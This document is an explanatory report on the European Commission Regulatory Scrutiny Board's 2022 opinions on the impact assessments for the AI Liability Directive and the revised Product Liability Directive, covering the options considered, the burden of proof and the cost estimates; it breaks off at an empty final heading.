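# The EU Regulatory Scrutiny Board's review of the AI Liability Directive and Product Liability Directive impact assessments

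## The Board, its verdicts and the two liability proposals

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, a body inside the European Commission, checks the quality of draft impact assessments before the proposals go any further. In these reports, a Commission department defines a problem, compares ways of dealing with it and estimates their effects. In April 2022 the Board reviewed two drafts on compensation for harm. One supported a new AI Liability Directive, which would help people harmed by artificial intelligence (AI) to prove their claims in national courts. The other supported a revision of the Product Liability Directive, a 1985 law that makes producers pay for damage from defective products whether or not they were at fault. The Board gave both drafts its middle verdict, "positive with reservations", and listed eight improvements for each. The Commission published both proposals that September.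 The revised Product Liability Directive later became law, and the Commission withdrew the AI Liability Directive.

### How the Board works

The Commission set up the Board in 2015 to replace an Impact Assessment Board that had existed since 2006. Ferris, in *The Role of the EU Regulatory Scrutiny Board*, describes the older body as a group of senior managers who reviewed other departments' work part-time. Members of the present Board work full-time. They serve one three-year term, which the Commission can extend by up to a year in exceptional circumstances. The chair is a Director-General, the rank of official who normally heads a Commission department, and the other seats are split equally between Commission officials and outside experts. A decision of December 2022 raised the total from seven seats to nine. The Board that reviewed the liability drafts therefore had seven seats, and according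 to the Regulatory Scrutiny Board's *RSB Annual Report 2022* (2023), it worked below full strength all year.

The Board's members are generalists, and all of them read every file. The Commission chooses them for their analytical skill and their knowledge of its Better Regulation guidelines, the standards that every impact assessment has to meet. It defended this arrangement in a 2023 reply to the European Ombudsman, who was looking into a complaint that the Board lacked environmental and social expertise. The Commission said the Board doesn't need such expertise because it judges only whether the evidence and reasoning are good enough, while the College of Commissioners, the Commissioners acting as a body, decides whether the policy is wise. In practice, the Board also comes close to the policy choice when it tells a department to analyse another option or to justify its preferred one better,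 and its opinion on AI liability does both.

A department may first ask the Board for an informal "upstream" meeting while its work is at an early stage. It submits the finished draft about four weeks before the formal meeting. The Board sends a checklist of weaknesses three working days before the formal meeting, and the department can reply in writing until the day before it. The discussion is usually on a Wednesday and takes about an hour per file. The Board normally issues its opinion that Friday.

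After a "positive" opinion, the file may proceed and the Board's comments are advisory. A "positive with reservations" opinion obliges the department to amend the draft first. The Board gives this verdict when a draft is largely satisfactory but has a few key weaknesses, or when the weaknesses are significant but the department has answered the checklist convincingly and shown where it will make changes. Both liability opinions appear to fit the second case, because the Board acknowledged the departments' commitments to revise but wrote that each draft "still contains significant shortcomings".

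The department does not have to bring the amended text back for a second opinion. The Board scores the version that goes to interservice consultation, when other Commission departments comment on the draft proposal, but it uses those scores for its statistics. The department therefore has a good deal of room to decide what counts as an adequate answer.

A "negative" opinion is stricter, because the department must revise the draft and resubmit it. After a second negative opinion, the Commission's Vice-President for Interinstitutional Relations decides whether and in what form the proposal may continue. The European Commission counted nine impact assessments with two negative opinions among 314 between 2016 and 2021, and it insists that the Board has no veto.

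Perhaps four in ten of the impact assessments the Board scrutinised in 2022 received the middle verdict, positive with reservations. The Board scrutinised 70 that year and gave 24 of them, or 34 percent, a negative first opinion, the second-lowest rate since it began work. The other 46 received one of the two positive verdicts, but the annual report shows the split only in a chart, without figures, so the share has to be estimated from neighbouring years. A Commission statement republished by IEU Monitoring puts first opinions in 2021 at 22 percent positive and 37 percent negative, which leaves about 41 percent with reservations. For 2023, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board's *RSB Annual Report 2023* (2024) lists 6 positive opinions, 23 with reservations and 21 negative. It describes the 46 percent share with reservations as a rise on 2022, so the 2022 share was below 46 percent.

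The Board's complaints were also typical. In 2022 it commented on cost-benefit analysis in almost 90 percent of the 78 files it handled, which included eight evaluations of existing policies. It rated the analysis of impacts as the weakest part of first drafts. It also often found too few credible options, or options designed to favour the one the department already preferred.

### Three routes to compensation

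A person harmed in the EU can have up to three kinds of claim that do not depend on a contract. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) on AI liability illustrates them with a traffic accident. The victim may have a claim against the driver for careless driving, another against the vehicle's owner under a national rule that does not require fault, and a third against the manufacturer if the vehicle was defective.

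| | National fault-based liability | National strict liability | 1985 Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the victim can sue | Any wrongdoer, such as a producer, service provider, user or owner | The owner or operator of whatever the national rule covers | The producer or importer, and in some cases the seller |
| Who can claim | Individuals, businesses, public bodies | Individuals, businesses, public bodies | Individuals |
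| For what damage | Injury, property damage and, depending on national law, economic loss, discrimination, or pain and suffering | Varies, for example harm to life, health and property | Death, injury, and damage to consumer property worth more than EUR 500 |
| What the victim must prove | Damage, fault, and a causal link between them | That the risk covered by the rule caused the harm | Damage, a defect, and a causal link between them |

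Fault-based liability applies to the most people and the most kinds of loss, but it places the heaviest burden of proof on the victim. A few Member States ease that burden by presuming fault once the victim has proved the damage and the causal link.

National laws impose strict liability, which does not depend on fault, for things like motor vehicles, aircraft and nuclear plants. The usual justification is that whoever profits from exposing the public to a risk should pay for any harm that results. The Commission found no strict liability regime written specifically for AI.

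Under the 1985 Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect. The victim does not have to show how it became unsafe. But producers escape liability if they prove that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market, or that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed it. Their liability also ends ten years after they put the product into circulation. Victims have three years to start proceedings once they have identified the damage, the defect and the producer.

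The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) on product liability explains that the Directive did not require proof of fault because, as production became more technically complex during the twentieth century, victims found a producer's fault very hard to prove. AI revives this difficulty and extends it to claims against people who are not producers.

### The robot and the stroller

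The Commission's main illustration is a scenario developed with its in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre. A company runs a fleet of autonomous cleaning robots in a city's pedestrian areas. One employee assigns the areas and supervises the robots from a remote control centre. One of the robots drives into a colourful baby stroller standing in front of an advertising banner with a similar pattern. The baby is injured, the stroller is damaged, and the father, who sees the collision, suffers psychological trauma.

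Many things could have gone wrong. The robot's vision system may have mistaken the stroller for part of the banner. The supplier of that system may have failed to distribute a corrective update, or the cleaning company may have failed to install it. The employee may have supervised badly, or the control interface may have shown too little information. Someone may have jammed the sensors, broken into the controls or put up a sticker designed to confuse image recognition. Fault is hardest to assign if the cause was an update that worked as intended, because nobody was obviously careless. In this scenario, earlier versions had reported too many obstacles that were not there, so the robots left patches of ground uncleaned. The supplier therefore raised the confidence threshold for classifying something as an obstacle, and the half-camouflaged stroller fell below it.

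Fault is hard to prove here because the robot was autonomous. It selected its own path into the stroller, and no human steered it or fixed that path beforehand. To sue the cleaning company for negligence, the family has to trace the collision to something a particular person did or failed to do, and then show that this fell short of the care the law requires.

Opacity also makes causation hard to prove. Suppose the family can pay for an expert, who obtains the technical documentation and the logs from the last minutes before the crash. She may find that the raw sensor data look correct, which counts against jamming. She may also find that the stroller is missing from the list of detected objects, and suspect that this is why the robot kept moving. But the route planner and the low-level controllers also run on complex AI models, and she may be unable to trace the harmful movement to any specific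 input. A court that requires the family to rule out the other explanations could dismiss every fault-based claim.

The claim against the robot's manufacturer looks better. A robot that hits a stationary stroller plainly lacks the safety the public expects, whether the flaw was mechanical or in the software. But the manufacturer could argue that the defect emerged only after the robot went on the market, and the developer of the vision software could argue that software is not a "product". The stroller was probably worth less than EUR 500, so the family would have to bear that loss. The father's trauma falls outside the 1985 Directive, and so does any claim that the cleaning company supervised its fleet badly.

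The European Commission acknowledged that AI systems with these characteristics were mostly not yet on the market and that it had no court cases to point to. It relied on expert studies and on opinions from its public consultation, in which 167 of 227 respondents agreed that victims could struggle to prove their case when an AI system is opaque and complex. Among businesses, 41 percent agreed and 28 percent disagreed, even though businesses are the more likely defendants. More businesses disagreed (45 percent) than agreed (36 percent) that it would be difficult to link damage caused by highly autonomous AI to a liable person.

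The Commission also limited the scope of the problem. It saw no special difficulty for victims in cases involving conventional software that follows rules written by its programmers, or AI that only advises a human. If a doctor acts on a diagnosis that an AI system suggested, the victim can still argue that the doctor's decision was negligent.

### Two assessments under one number

The Commission wrote two assessments partly because an accident like the one with the stroller gives rise to claims against different people, for different losses, on different legal grounds. It also thought the problems with the two sets of rules had different causes. A 2018 evaluation had found the 1985 Directive hard to apply to digital products in general, and proof difficult for many kinds of complex products, including pharmaceuticals, so the remedy had to be technology-neutral. National liability law seemed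 to cope with digital technology except for certain features of AI, so the Commission wanted measures for AI alone. These would make existing national claims easier to bring, without creating a new kind of claim.

The Commission's justice department (DG Justice and Consumers) led the work on AI liability, and its internal market department (DG GROW) led the work on product liability. Both worked under one planning number, PLAN/2020/9848, titled "Adapting liability rules to the digital age and Artificial Intelligence". This division is sensible in principle, but both proposals can cover the same robot, and the Board asked for an explanation of the overlap.

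The proposals share the aim of giving people harmed by AI the same level of protection as people harmed by other technologies. This aim dates from a Commission white paper of February 2020. On 20 October 2020 the European Parliament adopted a resolution asking the Commission to propose a civil liability regime for AI. The Commission collected initial feedback on its plans in July 2021 and held a public consultation from 18 October 2021 to 10 January 2022.

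By then the Board had given informal advice on both files. The upstream meeting on product liability took place on 2 June 2021. The European Commission dates the AI liability meeting to 30 March 2020, but this may be a mistake, because the advice it says it received there and followed also covers Parliament's resolution of October 2020.

The justice department submitted its AI liability draft on 4 March 2022. The European Commission gives the same date for the product liability draft, but the Regulatory Scrutiny Board's *Impact assessment / Product Liability Directive* (2022) gives 7 March. The Board discussed both drafts on 6 April and issued its product liability opinion on 8 April. That opinion focused on the size of the problem and the net effect of the proposal. The Board's other opinion, *Impact assessment / Liability rules for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), mainly criticised the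 choice of options and the credibility of the estimates. Both departments had to revise their reports before they could start the interservice consultation.

The Board shares its opinions only with the responsible departments until the Commission adopts a proposal. The public therefore first saw the two lists of improvements after 28 September 2022, when the Commission adopted both proposals and released them with the revised assessments.

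## AI liability: the options, the Board's objections and the Commission's revisions

The Commission's justice department compared three options for helping people like the family in the stroller accident. All three included the same rules on evidence. Option 2 added strict liability, and option 3 added a promise to reconsider strict liability later. The Board thought that promise made no real difference.

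### The three options

Option 1 would ease the victim's burden of proof. Two of its three measures build on the AI Act, the EU regulation on AI systems, which was still a proposal in 2022. The Act's main documentation, logging and oversight requirements apply to "high-risk" AI systems, and the European Commission treated the cleaning robot as one of these.

Under the first measure, the family could ask the cleaning company for records that the AI Act obliges it to keep, and a court could order disclosure while protecting trade secrets. If the family suspected that the robot's sensors were dirty and the company withheld the sensor data, the court would presume that they were dirty. This presumption is rebuttable, so the company could still show that the sensors were clean. It could also show that the dirt had nothing to do with the collision.

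The second measure is a presumption of causation. Suppose the instructions for use rule out poor light, and the family proves that the company sent the robot out at dusk. The court would presume that this breach of the AI Act caused the injury, unless the company showed, for example, that somebody had pushed the robot. The presumption would not help every victim. The records needed to prove a breach may not exist, and some AI systems that can cause harm fall outside the Act's requirements. The breached duty must also be meant to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered, so a breach of a physical safety rule would not help a victim of discrimination.

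The third measure would apply to every AI system, whatever its risk category. The family would have to show it was plausible that something the company did or failed to do led to the robot's harmful output. They would not have to explain how the software turned that mistake into a movement towards the stroller. This would help with the problem that the family's expert could not solve.

Option 1 does not change the national definitions of fault, so if the cleaning company had done everything right, the family's claim against it would still fail.

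Option 2 would add strict liability for businesses that operate certain AI systems. The cleaning company would have to pay for the family's losses even if it had made no mistake. The Board found the draft vague about this regime, so the Commission added detail. An annex, which the Commission could update, would list the systems covered. It would cover systems that operate among the public and can cause frequent or severe harm to life, health or property. Autonomous vehicles, drones and an outdoor cleaning robot the size of a small car might qualify, but a stationary robot in a closed area probably would not. Consumers would be exempt because they have little control over how such systems behave.

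The Commission also considered making these operators buy insurance. Victims could then claim directly from the insurer, which could recover the money from anyone else who was liable, such as the manufacturer of a defective robot.

Option 3 would adopt option 1 immediately and consider strict liability and compulsory insurance later, in what the Commission called a targeted review. Officials would examine which highly autonomous products had reached the market, how often they harmed bystanders, and whether victims still went without compensation. In the meantime, insurers could collect accident data.

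### An AI-only law for a general problem

The Commission relied on the EU's power to legislate for the single market. It argued that a company running robots in several countries faces different liability rules in each. But these rules, known as tort law, differ between countries for every kind of product and service. In its *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2022), the Board asked why this justified a law for AI alone, and how the variation in rules on proof was any different for AI.

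The European Commission conceded that the existing differences are not limited to AI. Its two main reasons for acting on AI anyway were the technology's economic importance, which it compared to that of electricity, and the likelihood that Member States would adopt their own AI liability rules and so widen the differences. It cited national AI strategies from Czechia, Italy, Malta, Poland and Portugal that mention clarifying liability. It added that a general harmonisation of tort law would meet strong resistance from national governments.

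The prospect of new national laws addresses the Board's objection, but the evidence for it was thin. A strategy that mentions liability is much weaker evidence than a bill, and Poland said in its strategy that it would be best to settle the rules by international consensus. The proposal would not have prevented divergence either, because all three options set only minimum standards and Member States could go further. The Commission admitted that some of the fragmentation it feared could still occur under option 1 if countries introduced their own strict liability for AI.

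### Parliament's reversed burden of proof

Parliament's resolution of October 2020 proposed two regimes. Operators of AI systems on a high-risk list would face strict liability and would have to carry insurance. Operators of all other AI systems would be liable for harm unless they proved they were not at fault. If the cleaning robot fell into the second group, the company would have to show that it had supervised and maintained its fleet properly. The Board asked why the draft did not consider this reversal of the burden of proof as an option. If the department thought the option unrealistic, it was to demonstrate this in the section on discarded options.

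The European Commission responded by comparing a rebuttable presumption with a reversed burden of proof and with an irrebuttable presumption, which the defendant cannot disprove. It kept only the rebuttable presumption. It argued that a reversal would depart further from the general rule that claimants prove their case, that governments might not accept it, and that it would put victims of AI in a better position than victims of other technologies, when the aim was equal protection. Finally, 63 percent of business respondents to the public consultation opposed shifting the burden of proof.

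Equal protection is the strongest of these arguments. If the burden of proof were reversed, a family hit by an autonomous robot would have an easier case than a family hit by a cleaning vehicle with a careless driver. Business opposition is a much weaker argument, because the same number of business respondents, 54 out of 86, opposed letting courts draw conclusions from a refusal to disclose information, and the Commission kept that measure.

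The Commission also made Parliament's idea sound more drastic than it was. It rejected a reversal of the burden of proof "regarding fault and causation", although its own summaries of the resolution describe a reversal for fault only. It gave its reasons in the description of option 1 instead of the section on discarded options, and it never estimated what a reversal would cost or achieve. The Board therefore received an explanation of the choice but no real comparison. Two years later, Parliament's research service (EPRS) still considered the range of options incomplete in *Proposal for a directive on adapting non-contractual civil liability rules* (2024).

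### Two options with the same score

The Board's most basic objection was that options 1 and 3 seemed identical in substance. The Commission could review any law once it had better evidence, so promising a review did not create a new option. The Board told the department to give the two options equal scores "at the minimum". If the department kept option 3, it also had to distinguish it from option 1 in both its measures and its expected effects.

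The department equalised the scores. It rated each option from -5 to +5 against the baseline, the expected course of events without the proposal:

| Criterion | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal certainty | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Preventing fragmented national rules | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Compensation and public trust | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Efficiency | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Coherence with other law | 4 | 3 | 4 |
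| Proportionality | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| **Total** | **24** | **21** | **24** |

Option 2 lost a point on legal certainty because the Commission could not yet define precisely which systems strict liability should cover. It lost another on coherence because an AI system could fall under strict liability while a conventional machine doing the same job did not. It lost a third because making claims easier to prove might be enough without strict liability.

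Some of these scores are debatable. The European Commission wrote that strict liability could prevent gaps in compensation "even more effectively" than making proof easier, yet it gave options 1 and 2 the same score for compensation. It noted that the risks of the relevant products were still unknown. An extra point for option 2 would have raised its total only to 22, not enough to change the ranking. The first three criteria all measure effectiveness, so the Commission also tried counting them as one. Option 2 then averaged 3.42, against 4 for the others.

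This left options 1 and 3 tied. The Commission chose option 3 and described the choice between the two as a "political decision". Option 3 at least mentioned both parts of Parliament's resolution (easier proof and strict liability). It also partly met the wishes of citizens, consumer groups and other non-business respondents, most of whom wanted harmonised strict liability. Among citizens, 68 out of 88 favoured full harmonisation.

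That settled the Board's complaint about scoring, but it did not make option 3 substantively different. The Commission accepted that the targeted review would not change the effects of the measures adopted at the first stage. Unlike a normal evaluation, which assesses whether existing rules have worked, this review would gather evidence on whether to add strict liability and compulsory insurance. But the department could have written that commitment to future work into option 1.

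### The estimated benefits

The Commission expected its preferred option to add between EUR 500 million and EUR 1.1 billion to the value of the EU's AI market. It started from the part of the market that legal uncertainty and differing national rules might affect. Deloitte, the consultancy that wrote the supporting economic study, had estimated this part sector by sector. The shares ranged from about 20 percent in fields such as real estate to about 40 percent in health and transport. For 2025 this gave a low and a high figure, and the Commission assumed that the new rules would increase each by 5 percent:

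- EUR 10.204 billion × 0.05 = about EUR 510 million
- EUR 21.342 billion × 0.05 = about EUR 1.07 billion

The 5 percent figure is the weak point of the estimate. Deloitte had predicted that harmonised rules would raise the value of affected cross-border trade by 5 to 7 percent in six uses of AI: autonomous vehicles, drones and delivery robots, traffic management, warehouse robots, medical diagnosis, and robotic lawnmowers and vacuum cleaners. That prediction was for packages that combined easier proof with strict liability, but option 3 did not include strict liability. The Commission took the bottom of the range and applied it to the affected AI market in every sector, instead of only to cross-border trade in the six uses. Deloitte expected the affected trade in those uses to be worth about EUR 3 billion in 2029, and 5 percent of that is only about EUR 150 million.

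The Board had complained that the study did not model the options in the draft. The European Commission acknowledged the mismatch but argued that the study was still relevant, because most of the gain would come from clearer and more uniform rules, which option 1 also provides, and because strict liability would apply to only a few technologies. This is plausible, but Deloitte had not assessed easier proof by itself, so no estimate supported it. The published range is also the same as in the draft that the Board criticised. The Commission repeated the range without the caveat about strict liability in the memorandum introducing its proposal, the *AI Liability Directive* (2022).

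### The estimated costs

On the cost side, the main figure was an increase in liability insurance premiums of EUR 5.35 million to EUR 16.1 million a year. The Commission started from the EUR 42 billion that policyholders paid for general liability insurance in 2019, and estimated AI's share from its share of the whole economy. It then made four adjustments:

| Step | Low estimate (EUR million) | High estimate (EUR million) |
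|---|---|---|
| Premiums linked to AI | 10.67 | 32.21 |
| Doubled, because insurers lack accident data | 21.34 | 64.42 |
| One third kept, where the new rules could matter | 7.11 | 21.47 |
| 15 percent increase from easier proof | 1.07 | 3.22 |
| Multiplied by five to reach 2025 | 5.35 | 16.1 |

For option 2, the Commission assumed that premiums would rise by 25 percent instead of 15, or by 35 percent if insurance were compulsory. The 35 percent rise would add between EUR 12.44 million and EUR 37.57 million in premiums. All three percentages are assumptions because there were no claims data from which to calculate them.

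The estimated benefit of option 3 is roughly 70 to 90 times the extra premiums, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The benefit is measured as market growth, without subtracting what businesses would spend to supply the larger market. The premiums also leave out some legal costs. The European Commission estimated that victims would save about EUR 2,000 per case on technical experts, while businesses defending themselves would pay EUR 200 to EUR 1,600 more. It could not say how many such cases there would be.

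The Board also wanted a section on "one in, one out", the Commission's policy of offsetting new burdens on businesses by removing old ones. The Commission added the section, calculated that the extra premiums would be at most 0.04 percent of all general liability premiums, and said the proposal would create no reporting or registration duties.

A separate study of household vacuum cleaners came closer to testing what the Commission proposed. Carballa-Smichowski and Duch-Brown, economists at the Joint Research Centre, examined the effect of making claims easier to prove without introducing strict liability. They used sales data from six EU countries for 2015 to 2019 to estimate how buyers choose between types and models, and what each model costs to produce. They then simulated higher demand for robot vacuum cleaners, because they expected clearer rules and better prospects of compensation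 to make people more willing to buy them. The European Commission reported a total gain of EUR 30.11 million to EUR 53.74 million across the EU for consumers, sellers and injured third parties combined.

This is a better measure of benefit than market size, but it provides little evidence about other kinds of AI. A household robot vacuum cleaner mainly endangers visitors to the home, while a fleet of street-cleaning robots puts thousands of strangers at risk. The study also could not compare the three options, because none of them would impose strict liability on owners of robot vacuum cleaners.

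### Sceptical businesses and silent governments

The Commission's case for a net benefit depends on legal uncertainty being costly for businesses, but many businesses doubted that this uncertainty existed. In the consultation, 52 percent of business respondents disagreed that it was uncertain how national liability rules would apply to AI, and 32 percent agreed. They split evenly on whether the EU should ease the burden of proof, with about 40 percent on each side. The Board asked the department to explain this scepticism and discuss opponents' stated reasons.

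The European Commission mostly offered its own interpretation of businesses' answers. It suggested that businesses had answered as potential defendants, forgetting that they could also be victims, and that they might have overlooked the indirect benefits of public trust in AI. It also suggested that many expected to escape paying under the existing rules because victims would be unable to prove their claims. These explanations are possible, but the Commission offered little evidence for them. Businesses may simply have expected the proposal to cost them more than it saved. The Board had suggested separating producers from users, but the main text instead separates small firms, which were more favourable, from other businesses.

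The Commission dealt better with the missing views of Member States, giving the candid account the Board had asked for. It acknowledged that authorities from only five Member States had answered the consultation, and that they were divided. It had then held a workshop, but most governments would neither support nor oppose the initiative. The Commission thought they were waiting for a proposal before committing themselves.

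### What the proposal kept

The European Commission proposed option 3 in September 2022. It described rebuttable presumptions as the "least interventionist tool" and said that reversing the burden of proof might hamper innovation.

Under Article 3, a court could order the provider or user of a high-risk AI system to disclose relevant evidence if the claimant had shown that the claim was plausible. People who had not yet sued could also apply for an order if the provider or user had already refused their request for the evidence. If a defendant disobeyed an order, the court would presume a breach of the duty of care at issue, which the defendant could try to disprove.

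Article 4 combined the other two measures of option 1 into one presumption that the defendant's fault caused what the AI system did or failed to do. To rely on it, the family would have to prove the cleaning company's fault, unless the court had already presumed it under Article 3. It would also have to be reasonably likely that this fault had influenced the robot's behaviour. The family would still have to prove that the robot's behaviour caused the injury, which is easy when a robot has driven into a stroller.

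*Exploring the AI Liability Directive*, published by the media-law publication MediaLaws, explained that the disclosure rules and part of the relief from the burden of proof would apply only to high-risk AI systems. For other AI systems, Article 4 would help claimants only if the court thought it excessively difficult for them to prove the causal link.

Under the targeted review in Article 5, the Commission would have to report on whether operators of certain AI systems should face strict liability and whether they needed insurance. The report would be due five years after the deadline for putting the directive into national law.

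## Product liability: the options, the Board's objections and the revised law

The Commission's internal market department had to decide which products, companies and kinds of harm the 1985 Directive should cover, and how much victims should have to prove. It compared three options for the first question and two for the second, and recommended one for each. The Board had some questions about the options but was more concerned about the estimates behind them.

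### Widening the law

Option 1a would extend the Directive to software and digital services that a physical product needs to work. In the stroller accident, the family could sue the supplier of the robot's vision software as well as the robot's manufacturer, and either could be liable for the whole loss. Both would also be liable for faulty updates. Companies that substantially modify a product and resell it, such as refurbishers, would count as producers. If a product came from outside the EU and had no importer, the victim could sue the manufacturer's authorised representative, a person or company in the EU appointed to act for it.

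Option 1b would add safety-relevant software as a product in its own right. Examples are medical device software and an extra module that the cleaning company downloads for its robots. The robot's manufacturer could escape liability for such a module by showing that it had no control over the module. Consumers could also claim for damage to digital property, such as the cost of restoring files wiped from a hard drive, but not for distress at losing family photos. If a non-EU manufacturer had neither an importer nor a representative, the victim could sue the fulfilment service provider, the company that stores, packs or dispatches the manufacturer's goods.

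Option 1c would also cover discrimination, data protection breaches and invasions of privacy. A job applicant rejected by biased recruitment software could then claim compensation from the developer without proving fault.

All three options would make clear that personal injury includes medically diagnosed psychological harm, which might help the father who saw the robot hit the stroller.

### Easing or reversing the burden of proof

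The other two options dealt with what happens in court:

| | Option 2a | Option 2b |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of defect and causation | The victim proves both, with help from disclosure and rebuttable presumptions | The producer has to disprove both |
| Defects that nobody could have discovered | The producer keeps its defence, but the test takes account of later updates | The producer loses its defence |
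| Property damage below EUR 500 | Covered | Covered |
| End of the producer's liability | 10 years, or 15 for latent injuries | 15 years for all personal injuries |
| Time limit for starting proceedings | 3 years | 5 years |

Under option 2a, a court could presume a defect or a causal link if the product did not meet safety rules, clearly malfunctioned, or was so complex that proof was disproportionately difficult. The 15-year limit would help people whose injuries take more than a decade to appear, for example after exposure to asbestos.

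Option 2a would keep the development risk defence, which covers defects the producer could not have discovered, but change the date at which this is judged. If a producer had updated a robot's software, the court would ask what the producer could have discovered at the time of the update, rather than when the robot first went on the market.

### Why the Commission chose 1b and 2a

The European Commission preferred option 1b to 1a because it thought a company's liability should not depend on whether its product is tangible. It rejected 1c mainly because data protection and anti-discrimination law already deal with the additional harms that it would have covered. Even consumer organisations had not asked for discrimination claims under product liability law.

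It rejected 2b because reversing the burden of proof and also removing the development risk defence would favour consumers too much and might discourage innovation. Its estimates did not settle the choice between 2a and 2b. Option 2b would cost about three times as much in extra insurance premiums as 2a, but at the high end of the estimates it would give victims five times as much extra compensation.

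The scoring also favoured the middle course. The Commission rated option 2b below 2a at easing the burden of proof, although 2b, a full reversal, would ease it more. It did so because it had defined the objective as easing the burden "while ensuring fair balance between producers and consumers". That balance is a legitimate political aim, but including it in the objective did much to determine which option scored higher.

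### How many claims?

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board found the draft "not sufficiently clear about the size and evolution of the problem". The department had little data because nobody collects EU-wide figures on injuries from defective products. One study estimated about 11 million product-related injuries a year in some product groups, but this includes injuries involving products that were not defective, such as falls from sound ladders.

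The department counted legal claims instead. The 2018 evaluation of the Directive had found only 50 to 60 court cases a year and acknowledged that this was probably too low. The draft extrapolated from a Dutch legal database, and the Board asked how well one country could represent all 27 member states.

In reply, the department added databases from Austria, France, Germany and Spain, and arrived at 209 to 452 court cases a year. This improved the estimate, but by less than the change from one country to five suggests. Only the Dutch and Spanish databases covered lower courts well. The other three contained mostly higher-court rulings, so the department relied on experts' estimate that these were about a tenth of all cases. It then scaled the result up by population, although it knew that claimants in some countries, such as Germany, tend to use national tort law instead. Interviews with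 lawyers and industry associations suggested six or seven settlements for every court case, which added 1,255 to 3,165 claims.

The Board also asked how far new product safety rules would shrink the problem without any change to liability law. The Commission said it had allowed for this by making cautious assumptions at the low end of its range. It gave no separate figure, so it left the objection largely unanswered.

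Better case numbers could not make the estimates precise anyway. The calculation for option 2a shows why. The department assumed that successful claims would rise by 7 percent for complex products, which make up a fifth of the industry, and by another 2 percent for all products. Together that is 3.4 percent:

| Option 2a | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Claims a year, in and out of court | 1,464 | 3,617 |
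| Successful claims (60 percent) | 878 | 2,170 |
| Extra successful claims (3.4 percent) | 29.9 | 73.8 |
| Deaths (20 percent) | 6.0 × EUR 20,000 | 14.8 × EUR 1,500,000 |
| Injuries (40 percent) | 11.9 × EUR 1,500 | 29.5 × EUR 700,000 |
| Property damage (40 percent) | 11.9 × EUR 5,000 | 29.5 × EUR 25,000 |
| Extra compensation a year | EUR 0.20 million | EUR 43.54 million |

The high estimate is more than 200 times the low one, mostly because of the difference in payouts. The number of claims differs only by a factor of 2.5, but the low estimate uses a payment of EUR 20,000 for every death and the high estimate uses EUR 1.5 million. Neither is a believable average. The Commission offered these ranges instead of the sensitivity analysis the Board had suggested, which changes one assumption at a time to see how much it matters. That analysis would have shown that the department needed better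 data on payouts even more than on cases.

### The cost of the preferred package

The European Commission wrote that the costs and benefits of options 1b and 2a are cumulative. But its table for the combined package lists the figures for option 1b alone. The last row below adds the two options together:

| EUR million a year | Extra compensation | Extra insurance premiums | Extra legal costs |
|---|---|---|---|
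| Option 1a | 0.07–14.47 | 1.21–2.41 | 0.41–1.02 |
| Option 1b | 0.15–22.13 | 4.35–8.69 | 1.12–2.75 |
| Option 1c | 0.17–47.70 | 6.55–13.10 | 1.83–4.50 |
| Option 2a | 0.20–43.54 | 14.35–28.71 | 0.41–1.02 |
| Option 2b | 0.99–217.70 | 41.73–83.46 | 6.90–16.96 |
| 1b and 2a, as published in the main text | 0.15–22.13 | 4.35–8.69 | 1.12–2.75 |
| **1b and 2a, added together** | **0.35–65.67** | **18.70–37.40** | **1.53–3.77** |

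An annex to the same assessment gives these totals, except that the lowest compensation figure differs by 0.01. The Board's opinion reproduces the same insurance costs from the draft. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2022) gives the correct figures for each option but no total. The table in the main text is therefore almost certainly wrong. It understates the extra premiums by more than three quarters, and it is where a reader would look for the cost of the recommended package.

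Even the correct total, an extra EUR 37.40 million, is only roughly 0.1 percent of the about EUR 33.38 billion that companies in the EU paid for product liability insurance in 2021. The department assumed that only 1 to 2 percent of those premiums related to liability under the Directive and applied its percentage increases to that portion.

Under this method, the premiums did not change when the department revised its case numbers, even though the highest estimate of extra compensation rose from EUR 52.14 million to EUR 65.67 million. Insurers who expected to pay out more would normally charge more.

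### Winners, losers and uninsured firms

The Board wanted the net impact of the package, accounting for all transfers between groups. The Commission added a description of each group's position but no net figure. Producers would pay higher premiums, victims would receive more compensation, and insurers would pass on their costs and earn about the same as before.

The estimates do not support that last claim. At the low end, insurers would collect EUR 18.70 million in extra premiums while victims received only EUR 0.34 million. At the high end, victims would receive EUR 65.67 million while premiums rose by EUR 37.40 million. Compensation mostly moves a loss from one party to another. Society gains if the threat of liability leads producers to make safer products, but the Commission had no estimate of that effect.

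The premium figures also leave out producers without insurance, who would have to pay victims themselves. About 21 percent of producers have no liability insurance. The share is 31 percent among small firms and 15 percent among medium and large ones. The Board told the department to acknowledge that it had probably underestimated the costs.

The department did so, but called the underestimate small. It feared counting the same costs twice, and insurers had said in interviews that uninsured producers mainly make low-risk goods. Clothing, for example, accounted for only 11 cases between 2000 and 2016. The argument is reasonable but may not hold for every small firm. According to a new annex, 95 percent of medical equipment manufacturers are small or medium-sized, but the annex does not include how many of them are insured. The Commission ruled out special treatment for small firms because a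 victim's compensation should not depend on the size of the producer.

### Refurbishers and discarded measures

The Board worried that making refurbishers liable could hold back the circular economy, in which companies repair and reuse products instead of replacing them. It also asked why the initiative did not cover repaired products. The Commission answered that ordinary repairers are not producers, and that refurbishers would be liable only if they substantially changed a product. The original manufacturer would remain liable for its own contribution to a defect.

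The Commission expected refurbishers' premiums to rise by 3 percent, which on its assumptions comes to only EUR 200,000 to EUR 400,000 a year across the EU. It thought that greater consumer trust, and less fear among original manufacturers of paying for damage caused by other companies' changes, would outweigh this cost. Business associations, including those of remanufacturers, supported limiting liability to substantial modifications. The reply was persuasive on the design of the rule but gave no figures for the predicted benefits to the sector.

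The Board also objected that the department had discarded measures because one group opposed them. The department replied that it had sought a fair balance among all groups. This changed little, as its treatment of a 20-year liability period shows. The European consumer organisation BEUC wanted 20 years, a French patients' group wanted no limit, and industry and insurers wanted to keep the limit at 10. The Commission chose a shorter extension without estimating what 20 years would cost or how many victims it would help.

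When the Board asked for all relevant combinations of measures, the department similarly replied that nobody at a workshop in December 2021 had asked for other combinations. It still offered no package that kept the burden of proof on victims but abolished the development risk defence.

### Criticism from ECIPE

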